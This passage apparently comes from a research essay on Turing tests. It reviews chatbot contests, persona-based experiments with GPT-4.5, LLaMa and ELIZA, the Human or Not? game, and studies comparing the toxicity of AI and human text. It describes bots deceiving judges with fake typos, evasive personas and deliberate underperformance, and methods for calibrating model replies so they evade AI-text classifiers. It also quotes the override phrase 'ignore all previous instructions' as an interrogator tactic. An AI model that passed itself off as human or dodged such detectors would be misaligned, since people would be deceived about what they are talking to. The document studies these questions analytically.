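But a program doesn't have to be abusive to exploit this weakness. Christian borrows the idea of stateless conversation from Richard Wallace, whose chatbot ALICE won the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, three times. Wallace was describing casual conversation in general, and he found most of it stateless. A program with no memory can also get by on small talk, or on the rambling jokes that won the first contest.

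### Typing errors and whimsy at the first Loebner contest

The first contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. According to Shieber, who was a referee, ten judges with no special knowledge of computing spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people. Each witness, whether program or person, had a single topic. The judges ranked the witnesses from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people.

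Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist III won, and five of the ten judges classed it as human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", and it often turned the judge's own words into a question, as ELIZA did. Any nonsense this produced could pass as whimsy. The program also faked typing errors, much as Turing had suggested in 1952. Nobody tested it without the errors, so we don't know whether they helped, but Christian quotes one judge who was won over because the program was "weird and funny, in a normal sort of way".

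The rules also protected the program by requiring judges to talk naturally and forbidding "trickery or guile". When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back later, then repeating the same question several times. Both methods broke the rules. Even with these restrictions, both humans had a better average ranking than any program.

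Faked typing errors are an example of artificial stupidity, which means making a machine perform worse than it could. The phrase is also a joke about machines that really are stupid, and Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003), a history of the prize, uses it that way. PC Therapist III was stupid in both senses. Its typing errors were deliberate, but it really couldn't follow the conversation, which its whimsy disguised.

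Later winners used other tactics. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the 1997 winner expressed strong opinions about Bill Clinton, and the 1998 winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island. Opinions let a program steer the conversation towards material its developers have prepared, and posing as a stranded child gives it a plausible excuse for not knowing things.

### Eugene Goostman

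The chatbot Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, so judges could attribute gaps in its knowledge to his age and odd English to his first language. At the Royal Society in June 2014, it persuaded 10 of 30 judges in five-minute conversations that it was human. The University of Reading, which organised the event, announced in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. An Imperial College London article, *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, reported objections from AI experts.

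Warwick and Shah's *Intelligent Agents* reproduces a conversation from Bletchley Park in 2012 in which a judge asks Eugene what its speciality is. It replies "Huh?" and asks where she comes from. When she says "the universe" and returns the question, it asks whether she makes a hobby of putting tricky questions to "little poor Jewish boys". The judge was certain that she had been talking to a human. Eugene had answered almost nothing, but it had made her questions seem slightly unkind. Its petulance was much milder than MGonz's abuse but served the same purpose.

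Popular Science's *Did A Chatbot Really Pass The Turing Test?* compares the persona of the chatbot Eugene Goostman, a 13-year-old boy who speaks English as a second language, to MGonz's vulgarity. It calls the boy's background a crutch, and says MGonz's vulgarity made judges blame a nasty person when they should have suspected a machine. It also considers the persona insulting to 13-year-olds and second-language speakers, since many of them can hold a conversation well.

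The score of 33 per cent met Turing's figure, but it wasn't clearly better than the program's earlier results. *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, a blog post about the event, gives its score at Bletchley Park as 29 per cent. With only 30 judges, a program that fooled a quarter of judges on average would fool ten or more about one time in five.

### Lies and misidentified humans

The Bletchley Park event included 180 tests, with five programs, 30 judges and 25 hidden humans. The organisers asked the humans to be themselves without revealing personal details, and allowed them to make things up. This let Warwick and Shah study how a person's lies affected a judge's verdict.

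One hidden human, asked whether they were following the European football championship, playfully claimed to be the Portuguese star Cristiano Ronaldo. The judge correctly identified a human, and Warwick and Shah think the obvious lie probably helped. Another human gave the judge nothing to respond to. This person claimed to have no name, couldn't recall going to school or having a job, and denied having been to Bletchley Park, despite being there at the time. The judge decided this was a machine. Warwick and Shah suspect the person thought the question about Bletchley Park referred to earlier visits.

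Judges also took some people for machines after they showed expert knowledge or made obscure references. Three judges at the 1991 contest thought Cynthia Clay, a Shakespeare expert, was a computer, at least one of them because they believed no human could know that much about Shakespeare. At Bletchley Park, Kevin Warwick was one of the hidden humans, and none of his six interrogators recognised him as human. In one conversation he joked about *The Good Life*, a British television comedy that the judge didn't seem to know, and the judge was sure that he was a machine.

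Some machines passed by being cheerful. One told a judge that it saw colours only as numerical values, then offered to tell a joke and told one about a robot at the doctor's. The judge was certain that it was human. Warwick and Shah selected these transcripts to illustrate particular points, so the transcripts don't show how often cheerfulness works compared with bad temper. But they include programs that fooled judges without showing any hostility, which counts against the strong reading, at least for short tests with lenient judges.

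### When an excuse is worth having

An excuse such as bad temper or poor English makes a bad reply weaker evidence that the speaker is a program. Suppose a clumsy program misses the point in 40 per cent of its replies, an ordinary adult does so in 4 per cent, and misses are independent. A miss is then ten times as likely from the program as from the adult, and three misses are a thousand times as likely. If the program plays a furious stranger, and real furious strangers miss the point in 20 per cent of their replies, a miss is only twice as likely from the program as from such a person, and three misses are eight times as likely.

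The benefit of a bad-tempered persona disappears as the program improves. If the program misses the point in only 4 per cent of its replies, as an ordinary adult does, judges can't identify it by its misses, and it doesn't need a bad temper to excuse them. The persona may even hurt its chances of passing, because a judge who mostly meets civil strangers has reason to be suspicious of an enraged one. The successes of PARRY and MGonz are therefore poor evidence about programs that can follow a conversation.

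Even weak programs could distract people without hostility. Humphrys considers Jenny18, a chatbot of 2001–2002, more impressive than his own MGonz. It posed as a flirtatious young woman in online chat rooms, and its author, Jake Kaufman, gave it 500 ways of expressing confusion. It was technically simple, but many of the men who talked to it were too aroused to notice. Humphrys concludes that such programs work by provoking an emotion strong enough to stop the user from thinking critically. Desire worked at least as well for Jenny18 as anger did for MGonz.

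The Loebner contest also gave an award to the most convincing human, and the winners' tactics varied just as much. The journalist Charles Platt, who won in 1994, said he did it by being "moody, irritable, and obnoxious". His account somewhat supports the idea that judges associate a bad temper with being human, but it is not a controlled comparison.

Christian won the same award in 2009 by being talkative and responsive. The contest's software showed each keystroke as it was typed, so he could interrupt, add to his answers and reply before the judge had finished typing. In one five-minute round he typed 1,089 characters, compared with 356 from the chatbot Cleverbot. He and the judge switched turns 492 times, while the judge and Cleverbot did so 33 times. No judge that year ranked a program above a human. Christian's method was friendly, but it depended on following the judge from moment to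 moment, which none of the programs could do.

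## Which personalities pass in controlled tests of language models

Language models can follow a conversation, so they don't need a bad temper to excuse replies that miss the point. They might still need one to seem human. Researchers can test this by giving a model a character to play and counting how often it passes. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the most informative test. Jones and Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the three-party Turing test with 126 of the university's students and 158 users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

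Each interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine. After five minutes, the interrogator judged which one was human and gave a reason. Participants played eight rounds each, four of them as interrogator, and Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. Games had a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, the rule-based therapist program of the 1960s. The language models received a basic prompt stating that they were about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. It also included recent news and details of the game. A persona prompt added a character and a writing style. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played with and without the persona, and GPT-4o only without it. The table gives the win rates, where 50 per cent is chance.

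| Machine witness | Students | Prolific users | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person in 73 per cent of games, and its win rate was significantly above chance in both groups. They were not simply guessing, because ELIZA would then have won about half its games too, and its score was low. An exact copy of the human participants would also have won about half its games, so GPT-4.5 passed as the human more often than an exact copy would have.

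Interrogators could not reliably tell GPT-5 or LLaMa from a human even in longer conversations. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), in the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports that three systems won at least 50 per cent of their games with suitable prompts. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the research included a replication in which 205 new Prolific users had 15 minutes instead of five. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

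The extra time may have made LLaMa, the only language model that played at both lengths, slightly easier to detect. Its 15-minute score was nine points below the 65 per cent it scored in five-minute games with Prolific users, which is the fair comparison. The drop could be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if character takes time to show. LLaMa still won more than half of its 15-minute games.

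### The character that won

The winning persona is a 19-year-old who is nerdy, introverted and "always very chill". The character is familiar with internet culture, writes in slang and knows little about most other things. The description includes no pettiness or greed, and "chill" is close to the opposite of hostile.

This is strong evidence against the strong reading, on which every machine that passes must actually show unappealing traits. If the persona passed because it was spiteful, a prompt that asks for calm would be a strange way to produce that spite. A prompt is only an instruction, though, and a model playing a relaxed teenager might still be curt or sarcastic sometimes. Jones and Bergen have published the transcripts, so anyone could count the insults.

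The experiment doesn't show that calm helps a machine pass as human, either. Jones and Bergen chose this persona because it did best in a preliminary study of five prompts and seven models. It differs from the basic prompt in age, slang, knowledge and temperament. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled with the persona, but these games don't show how much each difference contributed.

The researchers attribute the models' success mostly to manner and mistakes. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's statement about the study, Jones lists tone, directness, humour and fallibility as qualities the models could reproduce. Bergen thinks they won because they made mistakes as a person would. He adds that the models could appear human but were less good at working out how to do so. The basic prompt told them to pass as human, but most of the models given it lost most of their games.

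The persona of a shy teenager who doesn't know much hides the fact that the model could answer far too many questions to pass as human. This differs from the earlier chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old from Ukraine to excuse its inability to answer questions. Interrogators were looking for signs of too much knowledge. One of them picked a witness because "They didn't know something that any AI should know", and verdicts based on a lack of knowledge were among the most accurate.

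The chill persona still had to deceive, because the model was instructed to convince interrogators that it was human. In 19 per cent of games, the interrogator asked outright whether a witness was human. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". Any machine taking the test has to deceive in this narrow way, and GPT-4.5 did so without showing the other unappealing traits.

### What interrogators asked and what they noticed

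Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games, asking about such things as the witness's day or job. In half of games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12 per cent of games included a test of knowledge or reasoning. These categories overlap because an interrogator could try several approaches in one game.

Interrogators were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried to override the model's instructions with a message such as "ignore all previous instructions", but these tactics were less common. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. Interrogators chose their own tactics, so the differences in accuracy may reflect their skill rather than the tactics they used.

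Strange remarks and insults both take the witness out of small talk, where a language model has many examples to draw on, and both call for a spontaneous reaction. So the pattern gives some support to the weak reading, that a machine must be able to react badly when a person would. But most people who receive a nonsensical message from a stranger are puzzled rather than spiteful, so a machine that fails there probably does so because it doesn't show ordinary confusion.

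Interrogators mostly gave stylistic reasons for their verdicts. Linguistic style, such as a typing error or a "humanly" turn of phrase, accounted for 27 per cent of the reasons, and the flow of the conversation for 23 per cent. Many interrogators mentioned personality or a gut feeling. Verdicts were most accurate when they were based on a witness's ignorance or on how it handled questions, for instance whether it always asked one back.

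### Rudeness counted for ELIZA and against a person

Some interrogators took ELIZA for the human because it seemed too rude for an AI. ELIZA plays a courteous therapist, so they were probably reacting to its habit of turning questions back instead of answering them. They seem to have compared it with the AI assistants they knew, which answer almost anything politely, and concluded that such an uncooperative witness must be a person.

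In one game that Jones and Bergen print, hostility made a real person seem less human. The interrogator chose ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, over the person with 87 per cent confidence, and wrote, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile." The interrogator was comparing the witness with people, or with what people ought to be like. Charles Platt, by contrast, won his Loebner award as the most convincing human by being obnoxious.

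These anecdotes can't establish how often rudeness helps, but they show that its effect depends on the interrogator's beliefs about machines as well as about people. ELIZA lost more than three-quarters of its games, which suggests that seeming rude helps little on its own. GPT-4o with the basic prompt did about as well, so the default manner of a modern assistant was no more convincing than ELIZA's evasions.

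### Sassy and sardonic prompts

Two years earlier, the same researchers had tried edgier characters. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public two-party test online and analysed 4,730 games. They built 45 machine witnesses by combining OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with different prompts and settings. A witness's success rate is the share of its games in which the interrogator decides that it is human. Real people scored only 66 per cent, so a perfect imitation should have scored 66 per cent rather than 100 per cent.

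The best witness was GPT-4 with a prompt code-named Dragon, which passed in 49.7 per cent of 855 games. Dragon describes someone "young and kind of sassy" who might flatter the interrogator a bit or make fun of them. The character swears occasionally, types carelessly, speaks bluntly and is bad at maths. It is at most very mildly unappealing, since it is also a little silly, happy to play along and excited to be chatting to random people on the internet.

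Prompts with "sardonic" in their label did worse, with success rates from 20 to 35 per cent. This gap is weak evidence that interrogators preferred cheekiness to scorn, because the prompts differed in many other ways, and the rest of the data give further reason for caution.

Temperature, for example, is a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. The same text describing Dragon's character scored 50 per cent at a temperature of 1 but only 30 per cent, in 80 games, at 0.7, which is below the best sardonic result. With these numbers of games, chance is not a plausible explanation for a 20-point gap. The gap may not be due to temperature alone, because Jones and Bergen released witnesses in batches and improved the typing delays and other details along the way.

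Spelling had a similar effect. A version of Dragon with fewer errors scored 35 per cent in 57 games. One sardonic prompt scored 20 per cent with no errors and 24 per cent with a few, a difference that chance could easily explain. Changing the spelling could apparently matter about as much as changing the personality, so it is hard to attribute any particular score to sassiness or sarcasm.

Interrogators' explanations suggest that blandness was a bigger giveaway than kindness. When they decided that a witness was a machine, they often called it boring and generic, or said that its informality sounded forced. Their reasons for judging a witness human included humour, spelling mistakes and sometimes a lack of cooperation, none of which requires unkindness.

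The next experiment, reported in Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), used a slightly modified Dragon prompt under better conditions. It randomly assigned 500 Prolific users to one game each, as a witness or an interrogator. GPT-4 passed 54 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 50 per cent and ELIZA 22 per cent. Interrogators therefore couldn't reliably identify GPT-4 as a machine, but they judged real people to be human more often, 67 per cent of the time.

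Judges who called one of the GPT models a machine most often said that it was forcing a persona, was too informal, or lacked personality. They made the same complaints about real people. A machine can fail by showing too much character or too little, and conspicuous malice would probably sound forced as well.

Effective ways to detect a machine may also change as models improve. In the 2024 experiment, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75 per cent of the time, but in the three-party games of 2025 this was one of the weakest approaches. The comparison is rough because the formats and models differed, but it gives reason to doubt that any single human quality, pleasant or unpleasant, will remain a dependable test.

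### Rude players and vulgar bots

The best evidence that rudeness looks human comes from an online game built by the Israeli company AI21 Labs and described in *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023). More than 1.5 million people played it in its first month. Each player chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot, in messages of up to 100 characters, and then guessed which it was. Players were right 68 per cent of the time overall, 73 per cent when the partner was human and 60 per cent when it was a bot.

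The bots ran on several language models and had a wide range of characters. One was Maria, a production worker from Rio de Janeiro who is "witty and sassy" but "overall nice and funny". Another was Henry, a kind and caring vet from Honolulu who tries not to swear. But Henry's prompt also has him rudely direct anyone with a factual question to Google, which stops the model from showing knowledge that a vet wouldn't have.

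Some bots also left the conversation abruptly when the other player "offended" them or the chat became repetitive. The developers had added a rule for this small display of pettiness. Jannai and colleagues don't report whether the bots that left passed more often than the others.

They do report results for tone. The table converts their main figures into one measure, how often a player judged the other party to be human.

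| The other party | Taken for human |
|---|---|
| Bots, overall | 40% |
| Bots that used vulgar language | 48% |
| Bots, when the player commented on spelling | 45% |
| Bots, when the player brought up social media trends | 45% |
| Bots that used phrases typical of AI | 32% |
| People, overall | 73% |
| People who were rude or vulgar | 87% |
| People who asked for something an AI would refuse to do | 85% |
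| People who used phrases typical of AI | 75% |
| People who were overly polite | 69% |

Players took vulgar bots for human eight percentage points more often than the average bot, and rude people 14 points more often than the average person. Jannai and colleagues conclude that players strongly associated rudeness with humans. These results support the claim that bad manners help a machine pass, but they don't show that bad manners are necessary. Overly polite people did only four points worse than the average person, and players still took more than two-thirds of them for human.

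Bots gained almost as much from harmless cues as from vulgarity. They gained about five points when the player remarked on spelling, probably because the player had spotted a mistake and taken it as a sign of a person. Their gain was similar when the subject was social media trends.

Rudeness may have worked because it broke the rules that companies impose on their assistants. In the table, people who asked for something that an AI would refuse, such as advice on an illegal activity, also broke those rules, and they seemed human almost as often as people who were rude. Jannai and colleagues likewise describe foul language and controversial opinions as ways to exploit those rules. If that is right, players treated rudeness as a sign that nobody had trained the speaker to be polite, and the cue would become less useful once they knew that a bot could swear.

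None of these comparisons was controlled. Players chose how to behave, and rude players may have differed from polite ones in experience or age. A bot that swore may also have used more slang, or may have been replying to a player who swore first. A moderation service removed bot messages it flagged as abusive and ended the conversation if it flagged a player's message, so the figures cover only rudeness mild enough to pass moderation.

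Many of the human players pretended to be bots for fun, sometimes by opening with "As an AI language model". When a bot wrote something that made no sense, players often assumed it was a person badly imitating a bot. In such a game, swearing may mainly be a sign that the speaker has stopped pretending.

These prompts didn't work as well in a different setting. In their 2023 test, Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4 one of the prompts that Jannai and colleagues had published. It passed in 21 per cent of 43 games, about half the rate of the average bot in *Human or Not?*. Jones and Bergen's games lasted up to five minutes instead of two, and the interrogators didn't also have to convince anyone that they were human.

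### Does provocation expose a machine?

Some players of *Human or Not?* made provocative comments, hoping for an aggressive reply, because they thought only a person would lose their temper. This is a version of the test that the weak reading calls for.

Rudeness helped players slightly at most. Players who used rude or vulgar language identified bots 64 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for all players, and identified people 76 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent. Asking for something that an AI would refuse raised the detection of bots by about five points. If a calm reply to an insult were a reliable sign of a machine, rude players should have done much better.

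Polite players correctly identified people 81 per cent of the time but bots only 52 per cent. They were more inclined to believe that their partner was human, but no better or worse at telling people from bots, since the average of the two rates is almost exactly the same as for players in general. Rude players were better than players in general at identifying both people and bots, which suggests that rudeness, or something that goes with it, drew out a little extra information.

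The evidence is too limited to settle whether the weak reading is true. These bots weren't all calm under attack, since some had instructions to leave when offended and others spoke harshly. Players also had time for only four or five messages, and the moderation service cut off the worst abuse. Jones and Bergen's experiments filtered abusive messages too. None of these tests could therefore show whether a calm machine would pass as human under insults as persistent as those in the argument about human vice.

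### When the judges are friends

Strangers can judge only whether a witness seems like a person, but friends know how a particular person reacts and might notice missing faults that strangers would overlook. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who are you?* with their Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with a target they know and an impersonator who also knows the target, then has to decide which is which.

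The study began with ten groups of three friends and no machine. Interrogators identified the target in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not distinguishable from guessing. The friends said afterwards that they had relied mainly on word choice, typing habits, and signs of diligence or sociability, and rarely on signs of emotional instability. Each round had a set task, such as planning how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, which gave them little reason to lose their tempers.

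Wellyanto and colleagues built a chatbot to imitate the lead author. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro his autobiography, his personality test results, a profile of his writing style and relevant extracts from ten years of his messages. The judges were 20 of his friends, who had known him for two to 13 years and didn't know that an AI was taking part. They preferred the chatbot to another friend's impression of the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and to the author himself in 7 of 20.

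With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance. The second is compatible with a true win rate of about 18 to 57 per cent, so the machine might be a poor imitation or an excellent one. The experiment also had no deliberately weak machine to check that the judges could detect a bad imitation, as the other experiments did with ELIZA.

One friend's remark bears on the weak reading. He had called the machine incompetent and became suspicious when it didn't respond to the insult, because the real author "would've pushed back". Others noticed that the machine didn't challenge or disagree with them.

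Even this doesn't show that a model needs vices to pass as human. Pushing back against an insult is ordinary self-respect, and the friends of a calmer man would have expected him to let it go. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may also be to blame, because it told the model to stay on topic. More judges complained that the model exaggerated the author's style, for example by using too many emojis and repeating a catchphrase in the same form.

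### Separating unpleasantness from everything else

None of these studies varied unpleasantness alone. The prompts that succeeded differed from the others in slang, spelling, knowledge and length of reply, and in *Human or Not?* the speakers themselves chose whether to be rude or polite. A direct test would use one model and one persona, and change only the passage that makes the character easy-going or spiteful. It would also need to assign interrogators at random either to provoke the witness or to make small talk.

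If the strong reading were right, the easy-going version would fail in both conditions. GPT-4.5's 73 per cent pass rate already makes that unlikely for short chats between strangers. If only the weak reading were right, the easy-going version would pass during small talk but do worse under provocation, while a version that turned nasty only when provoked would do well in both. If neither were right, the easy-going version would do well in both conditions.

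Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that spite raised a machine's success rate from 40 to 48 per cent, as vulgarity appeared to do in *Human or Not?*. Experimenters would need about 600 games with each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Small talk alone would therefore require 1,200 games, more than Jones and Bergen analysed for all their machines in 2025. Provocation would require another 1,200.

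The judges would matter too. Nearly all of those described here were members of the public or students, and the evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. In 2023, interrogators who knew more about language models were more accurate, and accuracy rose with the number of games played. In 2024, knowledge made no difference. In 2025, neither knowledge nor how often interrogators used chatbots had a consistent effect. Practised interrogators who were free to be cruel and had half an hour instead of five minutes would test the weak reading much more severely than these experiments have.

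## What text comparisons show about missing hostility in AI writing

In a chat of a few minutes, a judge sees too few messages to know whether a machine is hostile as often as people are. Researchers can measure this by using software to compare large collections of human and AI text.

Researchers start with real social media posts and the replies people wrote to them. A language model then replies to the same posts, so that the topics match. The researchers mix the human and AI replies in equal numbers, use some of them to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell the two apart, and test it on the rest. If the classifier is right only 50 per cent of the time, it does no better than chance, and the AI replies pass as human, at least with that classifier.

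A classifier's high accuracy shows that the two sets of replies differ, but not how. To find out, researchers train another classifier on features that a person can interpret, such as length, emoji and rudeness, and measure how much each feature contributes to the classifier's decisions. If rudeness contributes a lot, people and the model differ in rudeness, but this measure doesn't show which is ruder.

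### What a toxicity score measures

The usual measure of rudeness is a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of how rude or abusive a text is. Developers ask people to rate comments, then train the classifier to predict the ratings. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) describes the ratings for one large collection of news comments. The raters saw each comment without the one it replied to, and most comments had four raters. Yue counts a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic. By that definition, 7.6 per cent of 1.25 million comments were toxic.

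Toxicity scores usually run from 0 to 1 and estimate how likely a comment is to be toxic, not how vicious it is, so an average score of 0.1 doesn't mean that one comment in ten is abusive. The scores also cover only one unappealing trait, since a greedy request or a polite lie can score close to zero.

Language models make some systematic errors when rating toxicity. Yue found that they often mistake the word "you" for an attack. Anthropic's Claude Haiku rated "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that human raters considered harmless, it flagged 12 per cent of those without a "you" and 51 per cent of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6 and 10 per cent of the same groups. Automatic detectors can also overcount in general. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), one detector flagged 3.1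 per cent of posts in a sample, while human labellers marked 1.8 per cent.

Classification errors distort a comparison less when they affect people and machines equally. Suppose a classifier catches 60 per cent of hostile replies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. If people are hostile in 10 per cent of their replies and a model in 2 per cent, the classifier will flag 10.5 and 6.1 per cent. The gap shrinks, but people still score as more hostile. But if people write "you" more often than the model does, a rater with Haiku's bias will exaggerate people's hostility. Bias of this kind could become a bigger problem. Google's Perspective API, the classifier used in much of the existing research, closes at the end of 2026, and Yue expects language models to replace it.

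### Nine models on three platforms

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) compared replies on X, on Reddit's politics forum and on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. They took 20 replies from each of 250 X users, 492 Reddit users and 59 clusters of similar Bluesky accounts.

Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, wrote one-sentence replies in the style of these users, using prompts that described each user's interests and way of writing. Most were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but one version of Llama 3.1 had 70 billion. The classifier distinguished the models' replies from human ones with at least 85 per cent accuracy for every model on every platform.

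Pagan and colleagues then tried to make the replies harder to detect, a process they call calibration. They added one kind of help at a time, starting from a bare request for a reply:

- A description of the user made almost no difference, and sometimes made detection slightly easier.
- Ten of the user's earlier replies, given as examples of style, lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points.
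- Relevant earlier posts by the user lowered it by a further 2 to 10 points.
- Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on human replies, helped some models and made others easier to detect.

As a last step, each model wrote 20 replies to every post, and a second classifier picked the one most likely to pass as human. This usually lowered detection accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points, but software still identified AI replies with 70 to 80 per cent accuracy.

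Models without the post-training that makes assistants polite were generally harder to detect than models with it. The large Llama was no harder to detect than the small ones. Pagan and colleagues suspect that post-training gives text a regular style that makes it look more machine-like. Politeness may be part of that style, but these results don't isolate its effect.

Calibration did least to remove differences in emotional tone. Before calibration, the toxicity score was among the most useful features for distinguishing nearly all the models' text from human text on all three platforms. Afterwards it mattered less on Bluesky but rose into the top three on X and Reddit. Each feature's importance is relative to the others, so toxicity could have risen because calibration fixed other giveaways, such as hashtags and emoji, rather than because the models became worse at matching human hostility.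 Word counts by theme also still differed after calibration, in positive emotion on Bluesky and X and in negative emotion on Reddit.

Before calibration, the models were probably too mild. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier version of this research, by some of the same people, as evidence that language models use much less toxic language than humans do. But after calibration, the most useful feature for identifying AI text on all three platforms was average word length, so a model could match human hostility exactly and still be detectable by its vocabulary.

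### Sounding human or saying the same thing

Pagan and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning each AI reply was to the real user's reply. They converted each reply into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two vectors. This is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the median similarity for three ways of producing a reply.

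| Platform | User description only | Calibrated, chosen for closest meaning | Calibrated, chosen to seem human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

Out of 20 replies, the one that seemed most human was also the closest in meaning in only 5 to 10 per cent of cases, and chance alone would give 5 per cent. Pagan and colleagues conclude that human style and accurate meaning are competing goals for current models.

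This trade-off is a bigger problem for social scientists, who want a model to predict what a particular person would say, than for a machine in the imitation game. The machine only has to say something a person might have said. Two people who answer the same post often make different points, so low similarity to one person's reply isn't necessarily a failure.

### Models that overdo it

Language models can also be more toxic than the people they imitate. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,186 real X users who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. Six models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek replied to the same posts as these users. In one condition, the prompt gave only an estimate of the user's political leaning. In the other, it gave the user's names, biography and 30 past tweets.

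About 5 per cent of the human replies were toxic, defined as scoring above 0.6 on the toxicity classifier Perspective. Models given only the user's politics produced few toxic replies. Toxicity rose when the models were given the user's past tweets, and Google's models then produced toxic replies at a higher rate than humans.

Nudo and colleagues also ranked each AI reply by toxicity against the 30 tweets in its prompt. If a model matched the user's usual range, about half of its replies would be more toxic than the user's median tweet, and only about 3 per cent would be more toxic than all 30. Nearly all the models leaned towards the toxic end, and the replies from Google's models peaked sharply at the top. This may be partly because a heated post could draw a harsher reply than the user's average tweet. But that can't explain why Google's models exceeded the 5 per cent rate, since people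 and models were replying to the same posts.

The models exaggerated harmless habits as well. Only about 13 per cent of human tweets contained an emoji and 4 per cent a hashtag, while over 49 per cent of Mistral's replies contained them. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji almost 20 times as often as people did. Its replies for politically neutral users also became more partisan when it had their tweets. When it knew only their leaning, 71 per cent of its replies were neutral, but when it had their tweets, only 13 per cent were. The models seem to have copied and overused whatever stood out in the examples, including rudeness.

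Language models can easily produce hostility, at least when their prompts contain some. Matching the amount in human writing is harder, and either too little or too much can reveal that a machine wrote the text. This may be why toxicity remained such a useful clue on X and Reddit in the Computational Turing Test. The models in that test also had examples of each user's replies, and some may have gone from too mild to too harsh.

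Models can also be toxic when they talk to each other. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) reports that most of the toxic content on a social network of AI agents came from many moderately toxic accounts, a pattern earlier research had found among people. Its cut-off for toxicity is 0.5, while Nudo and colleagues use 0.6, so the two studies' counts aren't comparable.

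### Newer models

The models in the 2025 comparisons are now old. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) used GPT-5.2, which is newer but no longer OpenAI's latest model. They had it add 15 comments to each of 120 Reddit threads about technology, games, entertainment and relationships, written by people before ChatGPT existed. GPT-5.2 wrote either without a persona or with personas modelled on real groups of Reddit users. Each persona specified age, gender and writing style and included five sample comments. The table shows the averages per comment.

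| Measure | People | GPT-5.2 without persona | GPT-5.2 with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 34 | 79 | 36 |
| First-person words | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.49 |
| Sentiment (higher is more positive) | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Toxicity score | 0.108 | 0.028 | 0.035 |

The personas brought length and first-person words close to human levels but barely changed toxicity, which stayed at about a third of the human average. When the model read 25 human comments before joining in, its toxicity score without a persona rose by only 0.012, compared with an overall gap of 0.080.

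GPT-5.2 was too mild even with a persona, whereas Google's older models were too hostile when given a user's tweets. The difference may be due to the models, the examples they were given, or both. Five comments from a group of Reddit users push a model towards hostility less than 30 tweets by one person during an election.

Further training may remove mildness fairly easily. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, three of a user's past exchanges on X and asked for the next reply. The model's replies expressed positive emotion far more often than human replies did. The team then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 human examples, which took about 100 minutes on a single graphics processor. The fine-tuned replies were closer to human text on every overall measure and were the hardest to distinguish from it. Fine-tuning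 worked better here than it did for Pagan and colleagues, perhaps because the two teams trained different models in different ways.

On Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents write all the posts, Chakraborty and colleagues found even less toxicity than in their own simulations. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) reports a classifier that separated Moltbook from Reddit text with 95.2 per cent accuracy, but the differences between the two varied by subject. In a community for personal confessions, the agents used fewer emotional and first-person words than people did, while in a technology community the main differences were in readability and complexity. The classifier was trained to distinguish two websites, so it might do much worse at detecting AI text elsewhere.

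### Whole discussions, with people as judges

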